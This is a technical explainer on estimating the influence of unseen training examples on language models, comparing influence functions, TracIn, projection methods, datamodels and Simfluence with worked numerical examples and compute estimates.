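# Estimating the influence of training examples that have not been seen before

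## What an influence estimate is and when an example counts as unseen

Training data attribution is the study of how much particular training examples affect a machine learning model's behaviour. Its basic quantity, influence, is how much including one training example changes some measure of the model, usually its error on one chosen test item. Developers use influence estimates to find mislabelled data and to decide what to train on next.

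Suppose a team has fine-tuned a language model on 100,000 examples and has an influence score for each. It then receives 10,000 more and wants to score them before paying to train on them. Gradient-based methods such as influence functions and TracIn would have to run a new computation in the large model for every new example. A simulator like the one in *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) keeps separate parameters for each training example, so it has none for a new one. The remaining option is a surrogate, here a small model that learns from the measured effects of past examples and predicts the effect of a new example from its content.

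A training example is an item the model learns from, such as a question with its answer, and a test example is an item on which the team measures the effect of training. The loss on an example is a number that measures how badly the model predicts it. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives low probability to the text that actually follows. At each training step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the model's parameters change), and shifts the parameters to reduce the loss. The curriculum is the sequence of batches, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training.

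### Removing, adding and replacing

"How much does this example matter?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ even when each is exact.

One meaning concerns removal: what would the model do if it had never trained on example *z*? Leave-one-out retraining is the direct way to find out. The team trains once on the full set *D*, trains again on *D* without *z*, and compares the loss *L* on a test example *t*:

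influence of *z* on *t* = *L*(*t*, after training on *D*) − *L*(*t*, after training on *D* without *z*)

A negative score means that *z* helped. Papers use different sign conventions, so readers need to check them before comparing scores. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) subtracts in the opposite order, so helpful examples score above zero, while *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) treats a positive score as harmful.

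The team with 10,000 new examples has nothing to remove, because the model has not been trained on any of them. It wants the loss after training on *D* plus *z*, minus the loss after training on *D* alone. If it does not plan to retrain from scratch, it wants the effect of training the finished model a little further on *z*. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) make this distinction for examples already in the training set in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. Retraining from scratch measures what an example contributed, and further training measures how sensitive the finished model is to it. To measure sensitivity, they continue training the finished model twice, with the example and without it, subtract one result from the other, and average over random orderings of the data. The subtraction is needed because most neural networks have not fully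 converged, so more training would change their outputs whatever the example. The same method should work for examples the model has not been trained on.

The difference between removing and adding examples matters in practice. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, compared rankings on a simple image classifier whose training problem has a single best solution, so that they could compute the effects accurately. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them still gave different results from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight. The effect of adding an example may also change during training. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that data which helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it, and that data which did little earlier may become useful once the model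 has learned the prerequisites. So a high score for one of the first 100,000 examples does not show that a similar new example is worth buying. A surrogate that learns only from past removals has the same weakness, however accurately it predicts their effects.

The remaining question is what the model would do after training on one whole set of examples instead of another. The usual shortcut is to add up the individual scores, but this can be badly wrong. If a hundred examples all teach the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but removing all of them leaves the model without it. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the influence of a related group is often larger than the sum of its members' separate influences. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore try to predict the loss on a test example after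 a model has fine-tuned on a given set.

### What retraining costs

Retraining can settle all three questions, but it takes many runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that leave-one-out scores for a training set of *n* examples require *n* + 1 trained models, which would be 100,001 for the team's original data.

Even that figure holds only if training is deterministic, which it usually isn't. Two runs on identical data can start from different parameters or take the batches in a different order, and they end with different losses. The effect of one example is often tiny compared with this noise. Guu and colleagues cite an argument that removing one example tends to change the loss by only a small or negligible amount, because training examples are redundant. With plain retraining, the only remedy is to repeat each run with new random seeds and average the results. The number of runs needed grows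 with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many.

If the team averages over 50 seeds, scoring its 10,000 new examples by retraining takes 50 runs on the old data alone and 50 more for each new example, or 500,050 runs in all. At an hour per run, that is about 57 years of machine time.

A method that needs less compute trains models on random subsets of the data, so that each run gives information about many examples at once, and then fits one score per example to the results. Accurate scores still require tens or even hundreds of thousands of runs, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). The method gives no score to an example that was in none of the subsets.

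### Kinds of novelty

A training example is unseen if it was absent from the runs or scores used to build the estimator, whether or not the large model trained on it. For example, the large model has already trained on the team's first 100,000 examples, but any that the team leaves out when it collects measurements for a surrogate are unseen. Researchers can therefore test an estimator by holding out old examples and comparing its predictions with the examples' known effects.

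Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, distinguish three cases:

- the training examples are unseen, but the estimator was built with data on the test examples;
- the test examples are unseen, but the training examples are familiar;
- both are unseen.

Two complications arise in practice. The new examples may be of a different kind from the old ones, as when a surrogate trained on trivia questions has to score legal contracts. Sun and colleagues test something like this with instruction datasets that they kept out of their surrogate's training. The large model may also change, because training it on the 10,000 new examples produces a different model from the one used for the measurements. Matlin and colleagues define the value of a data change relative to the checkpoint, the mixture of training data and the remaining training budget, so under their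 definition a score measured at one checkpoint strictly applies only to that checkpoint.

At minimum, the team in the example needs a surrogate that can handle unseen training examples, because one that can't is no use for the new delivery. Unseen test examples are less pressing, since many teams keep a fixed set of tests and can record the loss on each in every run. They matter when someone wants to investigate a new failure, such as a user's complaint about an answer nobody thought to test. A new kind of data is harder to avoid, because teams often buy data to cover what they lack. A changed model is mostly a question of money. The team can always collect new measurements, but if it has to do so after every round of training, the surrogate may not save much.

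Unseen examples also vary in how new they are. A light paraphrase of an old example counts as unseen under the definition above, but a surrogate could score it accurately by copying the old example's score. A good average result on unseen examples is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate generalizes unless we know how much those examples differ from the ones with measurements.

### Three yardsticks

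Researchers have mostly used three measures to judge predictions of this kind. Two are easy to confuse because both are rank correlations. A rank correlation (Spearman's, in all the work here) compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 when the orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Guu and colleagues use two measures to evaluate simulators, which predict the loss on a test example after every step of a given curriculum. The all-steps error is the squared difference between predicted and actual loss, averaged over all steps and all test examples. The final-step rank correlation compares the order of the test examples by predicted loss with their order by actual loss at the end of one training run. It is useful for methods that may predict the order of the losses correctly but not their size.

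Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. To compute it, one draws random subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. For each test example, one predicts the result of each training run by summing the estimated scores of the examples in that subset, then computes the rank correlation, across subsets, between predicted and actual results. A method's LDS is the average of these correlations over test examples. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes a typical set-up, with 100 subsets, several seeds per subset and up to 2,000 test examples.

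The invented numbers below show how much the two correlations can differ. Each cell gives the actual final loss, followed by the predicted one.

| | Trained on subset A | Trained on subset B | Trained on subset C | Rank correlation along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test example 1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.40 | −1 |
| Test example 2 | 1.50 / 1.50 | 1.60 / 1.40 | 1.40 / 1.60 | −1 |
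| Test example 3 | 3.00 / 3.00 | 2.90 / 3.20 | 3.20 / 2.90 | −1 |
| Rank correlation down the column | +1 | +1 | +1 | |

The final-step rank correlation is computed down a column. It is perfect in every run here because the predictor correctly predicts that test example 1 is easy and test example 3 is hard. LDS is computed along a row, and its value here is the worst possible. Anyone who used these predictions to choose training data for test example 1 would pick subset C, the worst of the three.

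The training set is the same throughout a column, so a predictor can score perfectly there without capturing anything about the effect of training data. A low squared error can also be misleading. A predictor that ignored the training subset and gave each test example its own average loss would have an error of about 0.01. That is lower than the table's average of about 0.04, which itself looks small beside losses of up to 3.2. A low all-steps error is therefore evidence that a predictor captures the effect of training data only if it is lower than the error of such a baseline.

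Real results show the same pattern. Chai and colleagues tested two crude gradient-based methods on a model with 410 million parameters. Both reached a final-step rank correlation of 0.963 on German–English translation, but scored slightly below zero on a sentiment task. A simulation begins from the true initial loss on each test example, so if the sentences that are hard before training are still hard afterwards, the starting order alone gives a high correlation. This explanation is likelier than the methods capturing the effect of the training data almost perfectly on one task and not at all on the other.

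LDS is the only one of the three that directly tests knowledge of training data, but it is sensitive to the randomness of training. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that with *R* training runs per subset, the measured correlation equals the true one divided by √(1 + λ/*R*), where λ is the ratio of the variance due to random seeds to the variance due to the choice of subset. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but the rank version behaves similarly. The paper estimates λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset and 0.19 for a language model on QNLI, a question-answering dataset. By that formula, a perfect predictor would score about 0.47 on CIFAR-10 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five, compared with 0.92 and 0.98 on QNLI. An LDS of 0.4 could therefore be close to the maximum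 in one experiment and well below it in another.

Because of the adding-up step, a predictor that accounts for interactions between examples also has to discard them to receive an LDS. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) includes a predictor whose direct forecasts for whole sets had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the actual results, but whose LDS on the same subsets was 0.386. Both figures depend only on rank order, so neither would change if a method overstated every effect tenfold.

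If the subsets contain the same examples that supplied the surrogate's measurements, a high LDS shows only that the surrogate fits those measurements. For the LDS to be evidence about the team's 10,000 new examples, the researchers need to draw the subsets from examples that weren't used to build the surrogate.

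## Why gradient methods need a new computation for every example

Gradient-based methods can score an example that the model has never trained on, without retraining, although most papers apply them to a fixed training set. The team's problem is the amount of computation, because each of its 10,000 new examples needs a forward and backward pass through the large model, and some methods repeat this for every checkpoint. The scores also go out of date as the model changes.

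### The influence function, term by term

An influence function estimates how the trained parameters would move if one example had a little more weight in the training loss, and how that move would change the loss on a test example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive it for the team's case, in which the example is new. Write *g*(*z*) for the gradient of the loss on the new example, *g*(*t*) for the gradient on the test example, and *H* for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss summed over the old examples. Then:

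change in test loss ≈ −*g*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient *g*(*z*) determines the direction and strength of the new example's pull on the parameters. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian adjusts this pull for the old examples, which keep the parameters from moving far in directions where the training loss curves steeply but allow large movements where it is flat. The test gradient converts this movement into a change in test loss. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters against the gradient.

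The formula keeps only the first-order effect, so removing an example gives the same number as adding it, with the opposite sign. It therefore can't capture the differences between adding and removing described earlier.

Grosse and colleagues multiply the test gradient by the inverse Hessian first. A team usually has few test examples and many training examples, so it makes sense to do this slow multiplication once per test example and store the result, a list with one number for each parameter. Scoring a training example then requires computing its gradient and taking the dot product with the stored list, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

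A model with one parameter shows how the computation splits into a stored part and a part that depends on the new example. The team fits *y* = *θx* to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), using half the squared error as the loss on each point. The best fit is *θ* = 1. Each point contributes *x*² to the second derivative, so *H* = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. At the test point (2, 4) the model predicts 2, which gives a loss of 2 and a gradient of (2 − 4) × 2 = −4. The stored part is this gradient divided by *H*, or −4/14, which the team can compute before seeing any new data.

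| New example | Its gradient at *θ* = 1 | Estimated change in test loss | *θ* after refitting | Exact change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | −2 | −0.571 | 1.133 | −0.498 |
| (2, 0) | +4 | +1.143 | 0.778 | +0.988 |

Both estimates have the right sign and overstate the effect by about 15%. Most of the error comes from using the old curvature of 14, although adding a point raises it to 15 or 18. The rest comes from treating the test loss as a straight line.

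The two rows differ only in the second column. Knowing that (1, 3) has a gradient of −2 doesn't help find the gradient of (2, 0). In this model the gradient is a one-line calculation, but in a language model the exact value requires a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on each parameter.

The example also shows that further training makes scores outdated. Suppose the team trains on (1, 3) and *θ* rises to 1.133. The test gradient is now −3.47, the Hessian is 15, and a second copy of (1, 3) has a gradient of −1.87. The second copy's estimated effect is −0.431, compared with −0.571 for the first. Training has changed both the stored part and the example's own gradient, so the team has to recompute both.

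### TracIn's sum over checkpoints

Each time training uses an example, the loss on a test example changes slightly. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines a training example's ideal influence on a test example as the total reduction in test loss over all the steps that used the training example. If each step uses a single example, the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in test loss.

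Measuring every step would mean replaying the run. TracIn, their practical method, relies on the fact that for a small step the reduction is close to the learning rate (the step size) times the dot product of the two gradients, and it computes this only at *k* saved checkpoints:

TracIn(*z*, *t*) = *η*₁ *g*₁(*z*)·*g*₁(*t*) + … + *η*ₖ *g*ₖ(*z*)·*g*ₖ(*t*)

Here *η*ᵢ is the learning rate around checkpoint *i*, and *g*ᵢ is a gradient at that checkpoint's parameters. The formula has no Hessian. A positive score means the example reduces the test loss, which is the reverse of the convention in the table above.

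In the regression example, suppose the team saved checkpoints at *θ* = 0.5 and *θ* = 1 and used a learning rate of 0.1. The test gradients at these checkpoints are −6 and −4. Scoring a new point requires computing its gradient at both checkpoints. The point (1, 3) has gradients of −2.5 and −2, so its score is 0.1 × 15 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.3. The point (2, 0) has gradients of 2 and 4, so its score is −2.8.

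Garima and colleagues state that the formula is valid for an example outside the training set. The score then estimates the effect the example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint, although it played no part in producing those checkpoints.

Using fewer checkpoints reduces computation but loses information. When Garima and colleagues used TracIn to look for mislabelled images, an early checkpoint turned up more deer and frogs, and a later one turned up more trucks, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. In a separate test on handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened out. Yet practitioners often use only the last checkpoint, according to *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions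 Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023). The paper also identifies an error in TracIn's derivation. An extra example at step 100 changes the parameters at every later step, but a plain sum over steps leaves out those later effects.

The quantities in the two methods differ in how often the team has to compute them:

| Quantity | Depends on | How often the team computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Hessian | Model and old training data | Once per model |
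| Test gradient × inverse Hessian | Model and test example | Once per test example |
| New example's gradient (influence function) | Model and new example | Once per new example |
| Test gradients (TracIn) | Checkpoints and test example | Once per test example per checkpoint |
| New example's gradients (TracIn) | Checkpoints and new example | Once per new example per checkpoint |

### Counting the operations

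A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a backward pass takes about four. Computing one gradient therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. If the team's model has 8 billion parameters and its examples average 500 tokens, the 10,000 new examples contain 5 million tokens. Computing one gradient for each example then takes 6 × 8 billion × 5 million, or 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. TracIn with ten checkpoints takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸, about as many as training once through the original 100,000 examples.

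Even if each run went through the data only once, the 500,050 retraining runs in the earlier calculation would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, five million times as many as computing one gradient per new example.

Scoring the new examples takes about as much compute as training on all of them once, because both require a forward and a backward pass on each example. That is acceptable if the team expects to go through its chosen data many times, but hard to justify if the pool is large and the team wants only a small part of it. If the team scores a pool of 100 million examples and trains once on the best 1%, scoring takes 100 times as much compute as the training itself. If it splits that training into ten rounds and rescores the pool for each one, the factor is 1,000.

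Researchers have mostly avoided the full calculation at the scale of pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. A gradient pass over all the data often costs more than $1 million, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls such a pass intractable and instead scores a random sample of 5 million documents for models of 7 and 35 billion parameters.

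### What better curvature estimates save

The exact Hessian of a large model is too big to compute. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million parameters, and its part of the Hessian has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Older methods approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient iteratively, without forming the matrix, but they often need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

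Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the amount of curvature in each direction. For the layer above, this takes about 50 million numbers. Fitting the approximation takes a lot of computation, but the team does it only once per model, and the product for each test example then takes little.

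Every candidate example still needs its own gradient, a problem Grosse and colleagues call the training gradient bottleneck. They tried two ways around it. The first is to compute gradients only for the 10,000 training sequences that share the most distinctive words with the test example. This takes little computation, but it discards the cases they found most interesting, where a training text influences the model through an abstract similarity and has few words in common with the test example. The second is to compress the stored part for hundreds of test examples so that all of them fit in memory, then compare each training gradient with all of them in a single pass over the training data. Both methods are useful to someone who investigates many outputs of one model, but neither reduces the computation needed to score a new training example. The first saves computation only by leaving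 most training examples unscored.

### What projection saves

Gradient methods discard the gradients because each one is as large as the model. A gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at half precision, so storing gradients for the team's 10,000 new examples would take 160 terabytes. Grosse and colleagues point out that reading full gradients back from disk would also be slower than computing them again.

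Projection makes gradients small enough to store. Park and colleagues multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. With high probability, dot products between the short lists stay close to those between the full gradients. Their method, TRAK, averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and computes a gradient for every example in each model. They say in a footnote that this extra step is easy to run in parallel and usually takes no longer than training a model from scratch. That is a modest amount of computation for a fixed dataset, but the team would have to repeat the step for the new examples in every delivery.

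Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, shrinks the two factors of each layer's gradient before multiplying them, so it never forms the full gradient. For an 8-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 projected numbers, its projection matrices take about 1 gigabyte, compared with 128 terabytes for a plain random matrix. LoGra also skips computing full parameter gradients in the backward pass, which accounts for about two of the six operations in the rule above. The other four remain because the example still has to go forward through the model and the error signal still has to come back.

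Choe and colleagues measured speeds with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one A100 processor. LoGra computed and stored projected gradients at 4,696 tokens per second, then compared training and test examples at about 79,000 pairs per second. Their EK-FAC baseline, which recomputed the training gradients for every four test examples, processed 12.2 pairs per second. At those rates, scoring their 10,000 training examples against 256 test examples would take about 58 hours with EK-FAC. LoGra would take 18 minutes to compute the gradients and half a minute to compare them.

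So LoGra is far faster, and it spends nearly all of its remaining time running new examples through the large model. This step takes eighteen minutes for 10,000 examples, so a team with that many examples and one model could reasonably use LoGra as it is. For the pool of 100 million, the same step would take about 123 days on one processor, and the team would have to repeat it for each new version of the model.

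Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found that LoGra spent 96% of its scoring time reading gradients from disk. Their method, *LoRIF*, reduces storage further by compressing each projected gradient more. They compared methods on a 124-million-parameter model, measuring accuracy by LDS. EK-FAC scored 0.39 and took 20 hours. LoGra scored 0.31 in 211 seconds, and LoRIF scored 0.34 in 287 seconds with slightly less storage. A plain dot product of projected gradients, which ignores curvature, scored only 0.06, so the Hessian is well worth approximating. These times exclude the initial gradient pass, which LoRIF makes slightly longer. The paper lists as a limitation that this pass can take about as much compute as training when a model is trained for only one or a few epochs.

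Another common way to reduce computation is to use only some of the model's layers. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found that the middle attention layers identify harmful training examples better than the first layers, which earlier work had recommended. If a method uses only layers from the middle upwards, the backward pass can stop halfway, but the forward pass still has to run in full.

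### Two newer methods and the cost they cut

Two methods from the past 13 months reduce the cost of attribution in other ways, but both help with test examples.

*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) removes the backward pass for each test example. Starting from the trained model, the method runs a series of gradient steps on the training loss with one training example weighted slightly up, then repeats the run with that example weighted slightly down. To score a test example, it runs the example forward through the two resulting models and compares their outputs. With enough steps, the difference approaches the influence-function estimate, so the method needs no inverse Hessian.

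This suits a company whose data sources are fixed and whose model answers billions of requests. The team's situation is the reverse. Accuracy in Ma and Nyarko's tests rose until about 200 steps, so each new training example would need hundreds of gradient computations, where an influence function needs one. A variant that uses one run instead of two halves the computation but still needs far more than an influence function. The tests also provide little evidence about large models, since the test network had only 110,000 parameters. On that network, the method scored 0.49 on LDS, and its correlation with leave-one-out retraining was 0.022.

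*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) builds on a more exact method named MAGIC. MAGIC works backward through every step of a training run to find how the final loss on one test example depends on the weight of each training example. Its estimates predict the effect of removing data almost perfectly when all the randomness of training is fixed. But each test example needs its own replay of the run, which takes an amount of compute comparable to training.

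Chen and colleagues arrange the results as a table, with a row for each test example and a column for each training example. Because differentiation is linear, measuring a weighted mixture of rows takes one replay, the same as measuring a single row. Their algorithms, MAGE and SPELL, choose informative mixtures and estimate the whole table from fewer replays than there are test examples. They outperformed the alternatives on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

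The table has no column for an example that was absent from the run. In principle, the team could insert its new examples into the recorded run with a weight of zero and differentiate with respect to that weight. The team would then have to replay the run again and compute the gradient of every new example at each step where that example would have appeared. Sketching reduces the number of replays across test examples, but it doesn't reduce this added computation for new training examples.

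### What the estimates are accurate about

Besides needing a new computation for every example, gradient methods can give inaccurate scores. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence-function estimates with the results of removing single examples and retraining. The correlation was 0.999 for logistic regression, a simple model with a single best solution, but 0.032, or almost none, for a small neural network.

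They traced the gap to five sources. Three of them are differences between the question that retraining answers and the question that the formula answers:

- retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the formula considers small moves away from the trained ones;
- practitioners add a constant, the damping term, to make the Hessian invertible, and this acts as a penalty on moving far;
- most networks stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, whereas the formula assumes that they have reached it.

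The other two are genuine errors. One comes from treating a curved function as straight, and the other from only approximating the inverse Hessian. In most of the networks tested, these two were at least ten times smaller than the first three.

Bae and colleagues therefore defined a target that removes the first three differences, the proximal Bregman response function or PBRF. For an added example, it is the set of parameters that makes the following sum as small as possible:

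(mismatch with the current model's predictions on the old data) + *ε* × (loss on the new example) + (*λ*/2) × (squared distance from the current parameters)

Here *ε* is the weight of the new example and *λ* is the damping term. For squared error, the mismatch is half the squared difference between the new and current predictions. In words, the model should fit the new example somewhat better while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. The influence estimates for the same kind of small network had a correlation of 0.974 with this target.

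In the regression example, suppose training had stopped early, at *θ* = 0.9. Adding (1, 3) and training to the end would raise *θ* to 1.133, but 0.1 of that rise would come from finishing training on the old points. The PBRF instead penalizes changes to the current predictions. With the damping term set to zero, it moves *θ* to 1.04, and all of that change is due to the new example.

The relevant figure depends on what the team plans to do. If it will retrain from scratch on all 110,000 examples, 0.032 is the relevant one, and Bae and colleagues' result is a serious warning. If it will train the finished model a little further, 0.974 is more relevant, because the PBRF is much closer to what the team wants to know. The PBRF also resembles the comparison with a control run that Wei and colleagues use to measure sensitivity.

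Influence estimates are reliable only for a little further training. Schioppa and colleagues proved that two training runs whose losses differ slightly can drift apart at a rate that grows with the accumulated learning rate. They confirmed on language and image models that influence estimates lose accuracy as training continues, even with all randomness fixed. The estimates did work over a few steps, and training briefly on examples with high influence on a mistake was enough to correct it. A score computed today therefore predicts influence only for the early part of the next training run, and the team would have to compute new gradients to predict it beyond that.

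*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) offers a later interpretation that is more favorable to influence functions as predictors of retraining. Because training is random, it treats a dataset as producing a distribution of possible models and examines how that distribution shifts when the data change. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation, because removing one example can move every later example to a different place in the batches, and small differences early in a run can lead to a quite different solution.

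Mlodozeniec and colleagues follow the effect of one example's weight through every step of a random training run. They prove that, if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the run settles into a minimum, this effect approaches the influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require a single best solution. A researcher can therefore train several models with different seeds, shift each by its own influence estimate, and treat the results as approximate samples of the models that retraining would produce. An estimate could be poor at predicting one retrained model but still be right about the average or spread of many.

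The proof's conditions limit its use here, because training of large language models often stops well before they converge. This approach also multiplies the computation that the team was trying to avoid. With 50 seeds, each new example needs 50 gradients, and the 10,000 examples together need 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about as many as five passes through the original training set.

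## Simulators with separate parameters for each training example

A small predictor fitted to records of many training runs can predict what other runs would have produced. It needs no gradients and takes milliseconds to run. The two best-known designs, datamodels and Simfluence, identify each training example only by its index, so they cannot estimate the influence of an example that was not in the recorded runs.

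### Datamodels: one weight per example

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, start from a fixed training set of *d* examples and a single test example. They draw random subsets, train a model from scratch on each, and record its output on the test example. They then fit a linear formula:

predicted output = *θ*₀ + *θ*₁*s*₁ + … + *θ*_d*s*_d

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if the subset includes example *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *θ*ᵢ is the weight of that example. The simulator doesn't take the contents of the examples as input. The weights are fitted with LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Without the penalty, 300,000 training runs gave a larger error than 10,000 runs with it.

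In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. At 17 seconds per network, this takes about a week on eight A100 processors. The same networks can be reused for every test image, but each test image needs its own regression with 50,000 weights.

On new random halves of the training set, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99. That figure pools all the test images, so part of it reflects the difference between easy and hard images. In a more convincing test, Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, retrained, and compared the change in output with the predicted change. Measuring changes removes the effect of each test image's difficulty, and the rank correlation was still 0.98.

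A sum of fixed weights works surprisingly well for a neural network, and Ilyas and colleagues say they have little justification for it. Later work partly explains why it works. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting one. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) proves that the weights are close to influence-function scores when training items interact only weakly. In a simple classification problem, the weights and the influence-function scores each had a correlation of at least 0.97 with leave-one-out retraining.

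Linear datamodels fit poorly when groups of training data interact strongly. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* describes a task in which a model has to chain three arithmetic steps, and several of the 24 groups of training data teach the same step. After 1,024 training runs, a linear datamodel had a normalized squared error of 0.669, compared with 0.071 for a version that allows for interactions among many groups.

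None of these predictors can usefully estimate the effects of the team's 10,000 new examples. The team could add a column to its old records for each new example, but the column would contain only zeros, so LASSO would give it a weight of zero and the example would appear to have no effect. Zhang and colleagues' kernel surrogate compares subsets by counting the examples on which they differ. Adding any new example raises that count by one for every recorded subset, which multiplies the prediction by the same constant whatever the example contains.

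### Simfluence: predicting the loss step by step

A datamodel predicts the result of a whole run and ignores the order of the data. The simulator that Guu and colleagues propose, Simfluence-Linear, takes an ordered curriculum and predicts the loss on one test example after every step:

loss after step *t* = *α* × (loss after step *t* − 1) + *β*

Each training example *i* has two learned numbers, *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ. At step *t*, the simulator adds up the *A*s in the batch to get *α* and the *B*s to get *β*. It starts from the true initial loss and applies the formula repeatedly, using each predicted loss to predict the next.

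To learn the numbers, the team needs only a log of past runs that lists the batches and the test losses. It chooses *A* and *B* to minimize this sum over the recorded steps:

Σ (actual loss after the step − predicted loss)² + *λ* × (sum of all *A*ᵢ² and *B*ᵢ²)

During fitting, each prediction starts from the actual loss before the step. The second term discourages large values, and *λ* sets its strength.

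With a batch size of 1, the problem splits into a separate small regression for each training example. Let *X* be a table with one row for each step that used example *i*, containing the loss before the step and the number 1, and let *y* list the losses after those steps. The solution is:

(*A*ᵢ, *B*ᵢ) = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

where *I* is the identity matrix. When *λ* is zero, this is the ordinary straight line through a plot of loss after against loss before, with slope *A*ᵢ and intercept *B*ᵢ. Suppose that the team trains on an example twice. The first time, the test loss falls from 4.0 to 3.0, and the second time from 2.0 to 1.6. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0.2. If the loss stands at 3.0 when the example next comes up, the simulator predicts 0.7 × 3.0 + 0.2 = 2.3.

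Each step of a simulation starts from the previous step's prediction, so an error at one step carries over to the next, multiplied by *α*. Old errors fade if *α* stays below 1, but if it averages 1.05 over 64 steps, an early error grows about 23-fold.

### Two examples that each halve the loss

Guu and colleagues illustrate the multiplicative part with two training examples that have *A* = 0.5 and *B* = 0. The test loss starts at 100. Training on the first example halves it to 50, and training on the second halves it again to 25. The two examples are equally useful, but whichever comes second reduces the loss by only 25 because the loss is already lower by then.

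An additive method has to assign each example a fixed reduction in loss. If it assigns both examples the first drop, 50, it predicts a final loss of 0. If it assigns each the average of the two drops, 37.5, it correctly predicts the final loss of 25 but wrongly predicts 62.5 after the first step. A third example of the same kind would bring the loss to 12.5, but the method would predict −12.5 using the average.

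The final loss depends on the order of the training examples when the simulator has both a multiplicative and an additive part. Suppose one example halves the loss and another subtracts 10 from it. Starting at 100, halving first gives 40, and subtracting first gives 45. With multiplication alone, order makes no difference, so two examples that each halve the loss take it from 100 to 25 in either order.

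The learned numbers also depend on the batch size. If the two examples that each halve the loss arrive in the same batch, *α* is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the predicted loss stays at 100. With batches of four, an example that changes nothing has an *A* of about 0.25, instead of 1 when it is alone. A simulator fitted to one batch size therefore makes wrong predictions at another.

The additive shortcut loses more accuracy on some questions than on others. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced a replay method that uses purely additive scores, yet it reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for a language model with 2 billion parameters when a random 1% of the training data was removed. Removing so little from a large set barely changes what the remaining examples contribute. The halving case, by contrast, concerns a short run in which a few examples account for most of the change in loss,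 as in fine-tuning on a small dataset.

### TracIn and influence functions as additive simulators

If *α* is always 1, the simulator can only add to the test loss or subtract from it. With a batch size of 1 and no penalty, the best *B*ᵢ is then the average change in test loss over the steps that used example *i*. The ideal influence that Garima and colleagues defined for TracIn is the total reduction in test loss over those steps. When training uses all examples equally often, the two differ only in sign and by a constant factor. *B*ᵢ can also average over several runs, which matters because scores from a single run can be unreliable. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports that five common methods were unstable, influence functions extremely so.

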